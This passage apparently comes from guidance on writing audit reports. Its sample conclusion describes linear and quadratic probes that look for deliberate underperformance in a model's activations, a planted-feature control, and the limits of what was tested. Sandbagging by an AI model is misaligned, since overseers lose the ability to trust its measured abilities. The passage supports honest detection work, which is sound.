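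The report should also say how often the same procedure found a planted feature of the kind the auditors want to rule out. The conclusion might read: "On 3,000 prompts sampled from customer conversations, linear and rank-1 quadratic probes at layers 20, 30 and 40 of the final checkpoint found no sign of deliberate underperformance. The same procedure found a planted two-way product in nine out of ten trials. We did not test products of three or more features, other layers, or prompts unlike those in the sample."
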